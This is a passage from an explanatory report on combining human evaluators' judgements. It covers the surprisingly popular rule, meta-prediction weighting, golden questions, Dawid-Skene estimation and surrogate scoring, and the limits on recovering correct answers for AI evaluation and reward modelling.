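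The assumption about popularity is much weaker than the jury theorem's, because an answer can be more popular when true than when false without ever getting a majority. Suppose that 20% of reviewers recognise a flaw in a program that uses an unfamiliar library. If those reviewers predict that 15% of reviewers will report it, and the others predict 5%, the average prediction is 7%, which is below the actual 20%, so the rule selects "flawed". But if every reviewer expects 68% of the others to agree, as in the earlier payment example, the average prediction for "flawed" is 39%, which is above 20%, so the rule selects "sound".

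Prelec and colleagues claim only that their rule selects the best answer given the available evidence. If the evidence misleads everyone, as when an innocent person's hair is found at a crime scene, the rule can be wrong too. They suggest wording questions to reflect this, for example by asking whether a large rise in global temperature is more likely than not "given current evidence".

People don't need to do the exact calculation for the rule to work. Some might consider only the possibility they think more likely. In the Philadelphia model, yes-voters would then predict 20/21 and no-voters 2/3. The average would be 6/7, still well above the actual yes vote of 67%. People who find the prediction too hard and answer 50% are a bigger problem, because they pull the rule back towards a majority vote. If half the crowd answered 50%, the average prediction would fall from 81% to 65%, just below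 the actual yes vote, and the rule would wrongly select yes.

People who want a particular answer to win could also cheat by predicting that few others will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people according to the truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, consider unpaid voters who care about the result, such as members of a department deciding whether to hire someone. Some always favour hiring the candidate, some always oppose it, and the rest favour it only if the candidate is good.

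Schoenebeck and Tao's mechanism asks voters for their preferences, their signals and their predictions of other people's reports. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no group of voters can gain by abandoning it together. However, everyone must know how many voters of each type there are, and they prove that the result cannot hold in general without this knowledge. Evaluators hired to judge AI answers may care little which answer wins. If so, careless predictions are a greater worry than strategic ones.

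### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups at MIT and Princeton (51, 32 and 33 people) each judged 50 statements, one per state, that the state's largest city was its capital. Online, 39 people judged 80 general-knowledge statements. Twenty-five dermatologists classified pictures of 80 skin lesions, which had already been diagnosed by biopsy, as benign or malignant. Twenty art professionals and 20 MIT students without art training estimated the prices of 90 modern artworks.

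Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.0005$). On the 290 items for which the researchers had also collected confidence ratings, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the side with the higher average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

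How much the rule helped depended on the questions. On state capitals, it made 48% fewer errors than the majority. These questions suit the rule well because the largest city is not the capital in 33 of the 50 states, and people who know the real capital can easily guess why others are wrong.

On the general-knowledge statements, the rule made only 14% fewer errors, even though the researchers had chosen statements so that the majority would be wrong about half of them, such as the false claim that Japan has the world's highest life expectancy. For 81% of the statements, the average prediction was that between 40% and 60% of people would answer "true", compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When people predict a nearly even split, an answer needs about half the votes to exceed its prediction, so the rule usually agrees with the majority.

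### Art prices and shared base rates

In the study of art prices, participants put each work into one of four price ranges and predicted how many people in their group would value it above $30,000. Most works sell for less than that, so someone who sees an unfamiliar painting has good reason to guess low. This prior misled the majority, as a similar prior misled the reviewers discussed earlier, who knew that only 10% of programs were flawed.

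A vote counts this reason once for every voter, even though the voters all share the same piece of knowledge. When a work was worth $100,000, an average professional had about a 30% chance of judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time.

The rule corrects for the shared knowledge because people also use that knowledge to predict how others will vote. If they expect few votes for a high price, a modest number is enough to exceed the prediction. For the artworks, the share of votes needed for a high valuation fell from 50% to about 25%. This removed the bias towards low prices, and the rule separated expensive works from cheap ones as well as the best individuals in each group did.

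The correction works only if some people vote against the majority. If all the reviewers of a flawed program vote "sound" and predict that everyone else will, no answer is more popular than predicted. The developer could instead ask reviewers whether they feel uneasy about the program. In the truth serum example, unease was more common than predicted only when the program was flawed.

These studies used small groups and, except for the skin lesions and artworks, questions whose answers are easy to find. Small studies can also miss a real benefit. Prelec and colleagues simulated questions that individuals got right 75% of the time and majorities 86% of the time. Even with simulated people who all reasoned perfectly, only about 40% of the simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 people showed a statistically significant advantage for the rule.

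### Capitals and science questions in a new sample

Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022), in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, collected a larger set of answers and meta-predictions. In one study, 89 people judged the same 50 statements about state capitals. Another used 500 statements about school science, 100 at each of five levels of difficulty. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, used these data to compare several rules, including one of their own.

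Their rule is based on the idea that people who are right tend to be better at predicting others' estimates. Participants estimate the probability that a statement is true and predict the average of everyone's estimates. The rule compares people who think the statement is true with people who think it is false, and adopts the answer of the group whose average prediction was closer to the actual average. In an example from the paper, the average estimate among six people is 60%. The four who think the statement is true predicted 75%, while the two who think it is false predicted 55%, so the rule selects "false".

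| Rule | Errors on 50 state capitals | Errors on 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Average probability | 23 | 126 |
| Side with higher average confidence | 11 | 90 |
| Surprisingly popular | 7 | 81 |
| Side with better predictions of others | 2 | 79 |

The surprisingly popular rule made 71% fewer errors than the majority on state capitals and 29% fewer on science. This supports the original finding that the rule helps most when an intuitive answer is wrong. It also did little harm where the majority was reliable. It made one error on the 17 states whose largest city is the capital, where the majority made none, and four on the 100 easiest science statements, where the majority made three.

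Zhang and colleagues' rule did best overall, but its lead on the science statements was only two errors out of 500. Its larger lead on the capitals comes from just 50 very similar questions. Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule works only if people with the right answer predict others' answers more accurately. Choosing the more confident side also did fairly well on the science statements, perhaps because shared misconceptions were less common there, making confidence a better guide to who was right.

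### Forecasting games and elections

A developer often needs to judge something that nobody can check yet, such as whether a piece of advice will turn out well. The rule has been much less successful in the tests closest to this situation, which asked people to predict future events.

In 2018 Michael Lee, Irina Danileiko and Julie Vi published a test on all 256 regular-season games of the 2017 American football season. About 100 people made predictions online each week, and the researchers concentrated on those who described themselves as "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 a week on average. They initially reported that the rule had predicted 174 games correctly, slightly more than the 172.5 for a majority vote of the same people. (A tied vote counted as half a correct prediction.)

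Another researcher then noticed a coding error. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* lowers the rule's total to 170, slightly below the majority's. The rule still did better than 69 of 94 media experts, but the study no longer offers evidence that the rule improves on a simple vote.

One of the examples in the correction suggests why forecasting is harder. Only 22% of the participants expected the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers. On average, participants predicted that 20% would pick the Browns, so the rule selected the Browns, who lost. The two-point surplus might mean that the Browns' chances were slightly better than people assumed, but the team could still have been likely to lose. Some people know for certain that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, whereas nobody knows the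 result of a game in advance.

*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports three further tests, with largely preregistered methods and analyses. Students predicted 216 football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 American elections, and a group of mostly basketball and betting enthusiasts predicted 465 basketball games. The researchers gave everyone a knowledge test so they could compare high scorers with self-described experts.

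| Events and participants | Average individual | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 52.8% | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, high scorers on the test | 54.9% | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 60.8% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, high scorers on the test | 67.0% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
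| Elections, self-declared experts | 68.2% | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, all participants | 61.8% | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule did worse than a majority vote when the researchers applied it to all the football students. Among people with proven knowledge, including the basketball group, it did slightly better than the other ways of combining votes in all three tests. Across those three tests, it made 534 correct predictions out of 791, compared with 521.5 for the majority. That difference is too small to establish that the rule is better. The website FiveThirtyEight, which used statistical models, did better than the rule in every test.

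Among self-declared experts on elections, the rule got 71.8% of the races right, well below the majority's 77.3%. This is probably because the group was so small. Its 32 members each predicted 25 races, so a typical race had about seven predictions, compared with about 26 from the high scorers on the test. With seven votes, one person can move the actual share by 14 percentage points, which is often enough to reverse the rule's choice. Overconfidence seems a weaker explanation. The self-declared experts' majority votes were slightly less accurate than the full sample's, but as individuals they were right 68.2% of the time, more often than the high scorers.

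The researchers suggest that the rule works better with knowledgeable people because they know more about both the subject and what others are likely to think. The results are consistent with this, but the differences are small, and the basketball study had no comparison group of less knowledgeable people.

### Recovering a ranking

Evaluators often rank several answers instead of choosing between two. With three or more options, more than one can exceed its predicted share, so Prelec and colleagues use a different formula. Let $x_k$ be the share of people who vote for option $k$, and let $g(i \mid k)$ be the average share that those people predict for option $i$. The formula gives option $k$ a score of

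$$V_k = x_k \sum_i \frac{g(i \mid k)}{g(k \mid i)}$$

and selects the option with the highest score. In the Philadelphia model, yes scores $\frac{2}{3}\left(1+\frac{1/7}{5/7}\right)=0.8$ and no scores $\frac{1}{3}\left(1+\frac{5/7}{1/7}\right)=2$. The second score is 2.5 times the first. No-voters also give the truth 2.5 times as much probability as yes-voters do, 5/6 compared with 1/3. The formula therefore shows which voters find the truth most likely, without using the truth as an input. To select the right option, it needs the extra assumption that an option's own voters give it a higher probability than anyone else does.

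Predictions are much harder to collect for rankings, because there are 24 ways to rank four items and 120 ways to rank five, and nobody could sensibly predict the share of votes for each. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, instead asked people for a single predicted top item or a single predicted ranking. They then applied the formula to one pair of items at a time, using two constants, tuned on a quarter of the questions, to turn each prediction into a percentage.

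In one experiment, 720 online workers answered 60 questions about the populations of countries, the earnings of films and the prices of paintings. Each question listed four items, such as the United Kingdom, Vietnam, Russia and Kenya. People's own answers were about as accurate as random guesses, and so were their predictions of other people's answers. Combining the two gave a much lower error. When people supplied full rankings for both parts, the method also did better than every standard voting rule in the comparison, even though those rules were given three times as many votes.

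More detailed predictions helped more than more detailed votes. People who chose one item and predicted the full ranking others would give provided more useful information than people who gave a full ranking and predicted only others' top item. Both groups found their tasks about equally difficult.

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, extended the method to lists too long for anyone to rank in full. They had 432 people judge five items at a time and combined the results into a ranking of 36 items. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, brought together the data from both experiments and measured how closely each method's full ranking matched the true one. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated ranking.

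| List and reports collected | Voting rule | Votes alone | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items; full rankings for both | Copeland | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 50 items; full rankings for both | Maximin | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 36 items; top-three votes, ranked predictions | Copeland | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 36 items; top-three votes, ranked predictions | Maximin | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Copeland's rule ranks items by how many head-to-head contests they win, and Maximin ranks them by their worst head-to-head result. The gains are large under both rules. However, *SP-Rank* adds new analysis but no new participants, and the two datasets come from the same research group and online marketplace, so they are not an independent replication.

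The researchers also used the true ranking to design the questions. They chose items six places apart, which made them easier to distinguish than neighbouring items. Both methods had this advantage, so it does not by itself explain the difference between them. But a developer who does not know the true ranking could not choose items this way.

*SP-Rank* suggests using such data to train reward models, which would mean asking evaluators both which AI answer is better and which one other evaluators will prefer. Its tests cover only countries, films and paintings. People may have a fair idea of what others believe about those subjects, for instance that a famous film must have earned more than an obscure one. Evaluators reading a long technical answer may find it much harder to guess which mistakes their colleagues will make.

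## Expertise: finding the evaluators who know more

The surprisingly popular rule uses the knowledge of better-informed evaluators without identifying them. A developer who could identify them could give their answers more weight, pay them more or send them the hardest questions.

### What counts as expertise

An expert on a question is someone who has evidence about it that others lack. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, model this by having experts draw their private signals from a more informative source than novices do. Expertise in this sense depends on the question. A reviewer who has used an obscure software library is an expert on programs that rely on it but may be a novice on all others.

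Developers can observe confidence, reputation and agreement with the majority more easily than expertise, but none of these is equivalent to it. People tend to be more confident when they give the popular answer, and a reputation for expertise may be based on little more than confidence. Agreement with the majority is the easiest to measure, but it is low for a reviewer who spots a flaw that everyone else misses.

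Even overall accuracy can be a poor guide to which evaluators would improve a group's answers. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) had AI models answer each problem from a 2025 mathematics contest many times and took the most common answer. One model got 90.0% of the problems right and another 73.0%, but a weighted mixture of the two got 93.3%. The gain is only one problem out of 30, and the researchers needed the correct answers to choose the weights.

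### Track records and golden questions

The most direct way to find experts is to ask evaluators questions that the developer can already answer. When mixed into an evaluator's ordinary work, these are called golden questions. It takes many of them to separate people of similar ability. If one evaluator is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the better one fails to score higher about 17% of the time after 50 golden questions, and 2% of the time after 200.

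Developers also use golden questions to decide pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test on such questions. In one version of the model, the evaluator reads a share of the questions carefully and guesses the rest, and the developer estimates that share from the golden questions. If the evaluator's effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially as the developer added golden questions. But evaluators who find the test easy can save effort by working only slightly harder than it requires, and the uncertainty then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions.

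The researchers conclude that a golden question needs a clear answer and should look like the rest of the work. If people split evenly on a question, you can't tell from an evaluator's choice whether they thought about it. To find such questions, the researchers use a reward model and keep the comparisons for which its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the tenth of predictions that were most certain matched the human choices more than 90% of the time.

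They tested the result with 90 online evaluators. Some golden questions came from this procedure, while others told the evaluator what to choose, as in "Please select the first option". For each kind, the researchers compared the accuracy on the remaining work of evaluators who got all the golden questions right with that of evaluators who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the golden questions that looked like ordinary ones.

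This selection procedure is better at finding questions people agree on than questions they get right. A reward model may assign its highest confidence to a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and the developer would then mark down the evaluators who avoid it. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the questions, but those experts may share the mistake, just as the trusted evaluators in a spot check may.

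Many preference questions have no single right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to measure how carefully an evaluator works on such questions. One is to have a senior reviewer judge some of the same items and count how often the two agree. This is inefficient when tastes differ. If careful people, including the senior reviewer, each have a 70% chance of preferring answer A, a careful evaluator will agree with the reviewer 58% of the time, and someone choosing at random will agree 50% of the time. On three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked items per evaluator.

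The other way is to show an evaluator some items twice. If $\eta$ is the share of items that the evaluator treats carefully and $\delta$ measures how much careful judgements vary, the two answers match with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a fully careful evaluator matches 95% of the time and one who flips a coin matches 50% of the time, so many fewer items are needed. The researchers also find that pay should rise steadily with the measured quality. The developer's loss relative to knowing the evaluator's effort perfectly then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so four times as many checks reduce it by three quarters. With an all-or-nothing bonus, the same increase reduces it by only slightly more than half.

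Repeated items measure care rather than expertise. Reviewers who have never used a library will overlook the same flaw on both readings and get a perfect score for consistency.

### Learning who is reliable from the votes alone

In the late 1970s, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate evaluators' reliability without any known answers. It treats the true answer to each question as a hidden category, and for this reason statisticians call it latent-class estimation. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the main ingredient, a "confusion matrix" for each evaluator, which lists how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, set out the procedure as a loop:

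1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a provisional answer key.
2. Use the key to calculate each evaluator's error rates and how common each answer is.
3. Use these figures and Bayes' rule to recalculate the most probable answer to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

For a program on which evaluators cast votes $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the third step uses

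$$P(\text{flawed} \mid v_1, \dots, v_K) \propto P(\text{flawed}) \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(v_k \mid \text{flawed})$$

In each round, the original method keeps a probability for every answer, while the faster version by Sinha and colleagues treats the most probable answer as correct.

The loop deals well with errors peculiar to one evaluator. If someone guesses at random, their vote is equally likely whether or not the program has a flaw, so it has no effect on the result. If someone has confused the two buttons, the loop counts their "sound" votes as evidence of a flaw. It deals less well with errors that most evaluators share. In the following example, programs 7 to 9 contain a flaw in a library that only D knows.

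| Program | Truth | A | B | C | D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flawed | sound | flawed | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| 2 | flawed | flawed | sound | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| 3 | flawed | flawed | flawed | sound | flawed | flawed |
| 4 | sound | flawed | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| 5 | sound | sound | flawed | sound | sound | sound |
| 6 | sound | sound | sound | flawed | sound | sound |
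| 7, 8 and 9 | flawed | sound | sound | sound | flawed | sound |

D judges all nine programs correctly, while A, B and C judge only four each correctly. But the provisional key contains the majority's three mistakes, so D scores lowest against it, with six programs marked right compared with seven for each of the others.

The error rates change how much each vote counts. A votes "flawed" on two thirds of the programs that the key lists as flawed and on one sixth of those it lists as sound, so this vote from A multiplies the odds of a flaw by 4. D votes "flawed" on all of the former and half of the latter, so the same vote from D only doubles the odds. A "sound" vote from A, B or C multiplies them by $\frac{1}{3} \div \frac{5}{6} = 0.4$. For program 7, which starts with odds of one to two, the result is

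$$\frac{1}{2} \times 0.4^3 \times 2 = 0.064$$

This is a 6% probability of a flaw. The same calculation leaves every other answer unchanged too, so the loop stops after one round, having assigned a 94% probability to a wrong answer.

The calculation multiplies the votes together because the method assumes that evaluators err independently once the true answer is fixed. Sinha and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that online workers generally don't know each other and can't see each other's answers. But A, B and C could overlook the same flaw without ever having met. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example with two types of item and two groups of workers, which the Dawid-Skene model does not allow for. In this example, the error rate of a plain majority vote falls exponentially, while that of Dawid-Skene falls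 much more slowly.

Evaluators who copy from a chatbot create the same problem, since their answers agree whether or not they are right. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models in a summarising task. They adapt the earlier scheme, which pays evaluators only for agreeing more often than chance. The developer also collects a language model's answers and calculates the chance rate of agreement separately for each answer the model gave. Two people who both copy that model then agree no more often than chance, so they score zero.

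The researchers tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective judgements. After accounting for what the model's answers could explain, people's answers had more in common than repeated answers from the same model did. This is enough to catch people who copy the model's answer or guess on some questions, but not people who work out their own answer and then blend it with the model's. The method also cannot show that what the human evaluators have in common beyond the model's answers is true.

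### What people expect others to say

Meta-predictions offer a way to find experts on a single question. Martinie and colleagues ask each person $i$ for the probability $P_i$ that a statement is true and for a prediction $M_i$ of the average probability that others will give. Each person's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{|P_i - M_i|}{\sum_j |P_j - M_j|}$$

and the group's forecast is the weighted average of the $P_i$. People count for more if they expect to differ from the rest.

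To see why this might pick out experts, suppose everyone starts from the prior $\pi$ and knows that the average forecast will be $a_1$ if the statement is true and $a_0$ if it is false. A person's prediction is then $M_i = P_i a_1 + (1-P_i)a_0$. Before anyone gets a signal, the expected average forecast equals the prior, so $\pi a_1 + (1-\pi)a_0 = \pi$. It follows that

$$P_i - M_i = (P_i - \pi)(1 - a_1 + a_0)$$

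The last factor is the same for everyone, so the weight measures how far a person's private signal has moved them from the shared prior, even though the developer doesn't know that prior.

In the earlier model of the Philadelphia question, the prior is 7/12. Yes-voters have moved up by 1/12, to 2/3, and no-voters have moved down by 5/12, to 1/6. Each no-voter therefore gets five times the weight of a yes-voter, which lowers the forecast from 50%, the simple average, to 31%. In the Columbia model, with the same votes and confidence levels, weighting raises the forecast from 50% to 57%. Both changes move the forecast toward the correct answer.

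Martinie and colleagues tested the method on 500 true-or-false statements about school science, with 459 online participants. They used a standard formula to make every forecast more extreme, which would turn the 31% above into 12%. They then scored each forecast from 0 to 100. Their method scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average adjusted in the same way. It beat simple averaging by about nine points on the hardest statements, but was no better than the adjusted average on the easiest. It also made no significant difference to forecasts of college basketball games, perhaps because none of those forecasters were experts.

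The weight does not depend on whether someone moved in the right direction. Someone who has misleading evidence or exaggerates can move as far from the prior as an expert. The researchers claim only that experts have larger weights on average.

Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, use a different feature of meta-predictions. People who reason better can often predict other people's mistakes, but the people who make those mistakes are less likely to predict the better answer. One of their questions asks how many times a circle revolves as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Most people (134) answered 3, the ratio of the circumferences. Only 16 gave the right answer, which is 4 because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle with four times the small circle's radius.

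Participants wrote down their own answer and one or more answers that they thought others would give. The researchers counted how many people gave each pair of answer and prediction, then looked for the ranking in which people mostly predicted answers below their own. If $A_{a,g}$ is the number of people who answered $a$ and predicted $g$, the method chooses the ranking that maximises the sum of $A_{a,g}^2$ over all pairs in which $a$ ranks above $g$. Suppose ten people answered 4 and predicted 3, and two answered 3 and predicted 4. Ranking 4 first gives $10^2 = 100$ and ranking 3 first gives $2^2 = 4$, so 4 comes first. The formula does not directly use the number of people who gave each answer.

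| Questions | Total | Correct by most popular answer | Correct by thinking hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 24 | 29 |
| The board game Go | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 35 | 41 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 34 | 36 |

The method made 18 errors across all 152 questions, half as many as choosing the most popular answer. On one question it selected a correct answer that only three people had given, while 74 had given the most popular one. Its errors tended to occur where the predictions fitted the hierarchy poorly, so a developer could treat a poor fit as a reason not to rely on the result.

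The ranking depends on who predicts whose answer, so it does not always put the true answer first. People who think the Earth is flat know that most others think it is round, while someone who has never met a flat-earther may not think to predict that answer. If enough flat-earthers took part in a survey, the method could rank their answer first. Group size can also matter, because the formula uses counts. With only the answers 3 and 4, if 13 of the 134 people who answered 3 had predicted 4, and 12 of the 16 who answered 4 had predicted 3, the wrong answer would have ranked first.

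### Scoring against an unreliable answer key

Surrogate scoring rules estimate how well each evaluator would have scored against the truth. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, begin with a reference answer $z$ that is sometimes wrong. Let $e_+$ be the probability that the reference says "sound" when a program is flawed, and $e_-$ the probability that it says "flawed" when the program is sound. Let $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ be the scores that a proper scoring rule would give to a reported probability $q$ if the program were flawed or sound. The surrogate score is

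$$R(q, \text{flawed}) = \frac{(1-e_-)\,S(q,1) - e_+\,S(q,0)}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

$$R(q, \text{sound}) = \frac{(1-e_+)\,S(q,0) - e_-\,S(q,1)}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

Suppose both error rates are 20% and the scoring rule is one minus the squared error. An evaluator who reports a 90% chance of a flaw should score 0.99 if the program is flawed and 0.19 if it is sound. The surrogate score is 1.26 if the reference answer is "flawed" and −0.08 if it is "sound". For a flawed program, the average surrogate score is $0.8 \times 1.26 - 0.2 \times 0.08$, or 0.99, the same as the score against the truth.

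With no outside reference, the developer uses the report of a randomly chosen peer and estimates the error rates from how often peers agree. If $p$ is the share of flawed programs, the proportions of single reports, pairs and triples that all say "flawed" are

$$\alpha = p(1-e_+) + (1-p)e_-$$

$$\beta = p(1-e_+)^2 + (1-p)e_-^2$$

$$\gamma = p(1-e_+)^3 + (1-p)e_-^3$$

The developer can count $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and solve for the three unknowns, but must also know whether more or less than half of the programs are flawed, to rule out the reversed reports discussed earlier. With enough evaluators and programs, honesty is then each evaluator's best choice as long as the others' reports contain some information, whatever strategy they use.

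The equations assume that evaluators err independently and that their error rates are the same for every program. Suppose 20% of programs have an ordinary flaw, which each evaluator has an 80% chance of reporting, and another 20% have a flaw in the unfamiliar library, which each has only a 20% chance of reporting. Evaluators also report a flaw in 20% of sound programs. Programs with the library flaw therefore get the same pattern of reports as sound ones, and the equations give $p = 0.2$ and error rates of 20%, although 40% of the programs are flawed and evaluators miss half of the flaws. On a program with the library flaw, an expert who reports a 90% chance of a flaw scores 0.19 on average, while someone who reports a 10% chance scores 0.99.

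The method did well on real data. Liu, Wang and Chen applied it to 14 datasets, seven from forecasting projects and seven from the experiments of Prelec and colleagues. Under two common scoring rules, its scores correlated above 0.8 with evaluators' true accuracy in nine datasets, compared with at most six for the best of four other methods. But the majority was right on 86 to 96% of the questions in the forecasting datasets, so anyone who agreed with their peers there was usually right. In the other seven datasets, the majority was right on 58 to 76% of the questions.

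Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used such scores to choose experts. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of only the top-scoring 10% of participants, or the top ten people if 10% was fewer than ten. Across 14 datasets, this was more consistently accurate than four existing methods, including a simple average and one based on meta-predictions. They found no significant difference between the five ways they tried of scoring people against their peers.

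### When the known answers are the easy ones

The questions developers can already answer are usually easier than the ones they most need help with, so a track record on them identifies the right people only if skill carries over to the harder questions. In the table of nine programs, D is right about all six ordinary ones and the others are right about four each, so golden questions drawn from those six would favour D. But knowing one library does not make someone better at finding ordinary flaws, and if D had also been right about four, the golden questions would have shown no difference. Even with a good record, D may still be outweighed by the others. If the developer treats the votes as independent and thinks flaws and soundness equally likely at first, D must be right more than 8/9 of the time to outweigh three people who disagree and are each right two thirds of the time.

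Dawid-Skene and surrogate scoring don't need known answers, but they apply error rates estimated from the whole set of questions to each question. If the table contained only one program with the library flaw, D would agree with the majority more often than anyone else and would have the best estimated record. Dawid-Skene would still give that program only a 21% chance of being flawed. With more such programs, the estimate would be worse, because D would appear less reliable.

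Methods based on meta-predictions do better because they are designed to detect expertise on the question itself. Suppose D reports a 90% chance of a flaw and expects the others to average 25%, while A, B and C each report 15% and expect an average of 17%. The simple average is 34%, but the weighting by Martinie and colleagues gives 84%. The higher figure depends on D realising that the others will miss the flaw. If D assumed the flaw was obvious and expected an average of 85%, the weighted forecast would be 49%.

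The developer would also get 84% if D had misread the code and knew that nobody else would agree. Golden questions can identify an evaluator who often makes such mistakes on easier programs, but they cannot show whether D is right about this program.

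## Recoverability: when no method can extract the correct answer

In the last example, the developer could not use a better formula to determine whether D had found a real flaw or misread the code, because the evaluators would report the same numbers either way.

A correct answer is recoverable from people's reports only if different truths would produce different patterns of reports. The argument that some answers are not recoverable is short:

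1. Any method that uses only the reports gives the same answer whenever the reports are the same.
2. On some questions, people would give the same reports in two possible situations that have different correct answers.
3. On those questions, every such method is therefore wrong in at least one of the two situations.

Randomizing the method's answer does not avoid this. If a method chooses "flawed" 90% of the time after seeing certain reports, it is right 90% of the time when those reports are about a flawed program and 10% of the time when they are about a sound one.

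Bayes' rule extends the argument to reports that are only slightly more likely under one truth than the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{reports})}{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{reports})} = \frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{flawed})}{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{sound})}$$

The closer the last ratio is to one, the less the developer learns. If it equals one, the reports don't change the odds.

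The premise that the reports are identical is the one to dispute, because it depends on what the developer asks and assumes. Meta-predictions could separate the Philadelphia question from the Columbia question when votes and confidence ratings could not, but even meta-predictions can be identical when the truth differs.

### A real flaw and a fringe belief

Suppose 100 evaluators review a program. Seventy approve it and 30 report a flaw. Those who approve predict that 83% of evaluators will approve, and those who report a flaw predict 73%, so the average predicted approval is 80%. The surprisingly popular rule selects "flawed", because 30% reported a flaw and the average prediction was only 20%.

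In one version of the story, the flaw is real. The dissenters have used the library that causes it, and they know that most evaluators have not. This version can satisfy every assumption behind the rule. Everyone might know that 30% of evaluators object to a flawed program and 5% to a sound one, and start from a 5/9 probability of a flaw. By Bayes' rule, the dissenters are then 88% sure that the program is flawed, and the others are 52% sure that it is sound. The dissenters predict that 73% of evaluators will call the program sound, and the others predict 83%.

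In the other version, the program is sound. The dissenters all took an online course that wrongly taught them that a harmless function leaks passwords, and they object to any program that uses it. They know their belief is unpopular. The other evaluators have heard of it but underestimate how many colleagues hold it. The votes, confidence levels and predictions are the same as before, so the rule again selects the dissenters' answer, which is now wrong.

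The proof behind the rule assumes that people know how the vote would go if each answer were true, which rules out the fringe belief. If the evaluators had known that 30% would object whether or not the program was flawed, they would all have predicted 70% approval, and neither answer would have been surprisingly popular. But the developer cannot check this assumption from the reports, which are the same whether or not it holds.

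Asking more questions about other people's opinions may not help, because experts and people with a fringe belief both know that they are in the minority, and both think the majority is missing something. A question about the program itself is more promising. The developer could ask the dissenters for an input that makes the program reveal a password, which only someone who has found a real flaw could supply.

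The developer may also have reason to think that one version is more common. If surprising minorities were right in four out of five similar cases, the dissenters are probably right in this one too. But the developer must have learned the answers to those earlier cases in some other way.

### Evidence that nobody has

When some evaluators dissent, the developer at least knows that something may be wrong. Suppose instead that the program has a flaw that appears only on a type of computer that none of the evaluators owns. All 100 approve the program and predict that everyone else will too, as they would if it were sound. If 5% of the programs that get unanimous approval have such a flaw, the probability that this program has one is 5%, and asking more people with the same types of computer won't change that.

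Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when evidence is misleading or missing, "the answer that best fits the evidence may be incorrect".

### Telling mistakes from values

A similar problem arises when developers use human judgements to learn what people want. Suppose an evaluator rejects every program that leaks passwords, except those that leak them through one particular library. The evaluator may want secure programs but be unable to recognise this leak, or may recognise it and like it. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the developer cannot tell which is true by collecting more of them. The second explanation seems absurd only because of what we already believe about people.

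Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour $\pi$ and includes all the person's biases and mistakes:

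$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even an observer who knows a person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly cannot work out the person's reward function. Every reward function $R$ fits the behaviour, because there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. So whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the system falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

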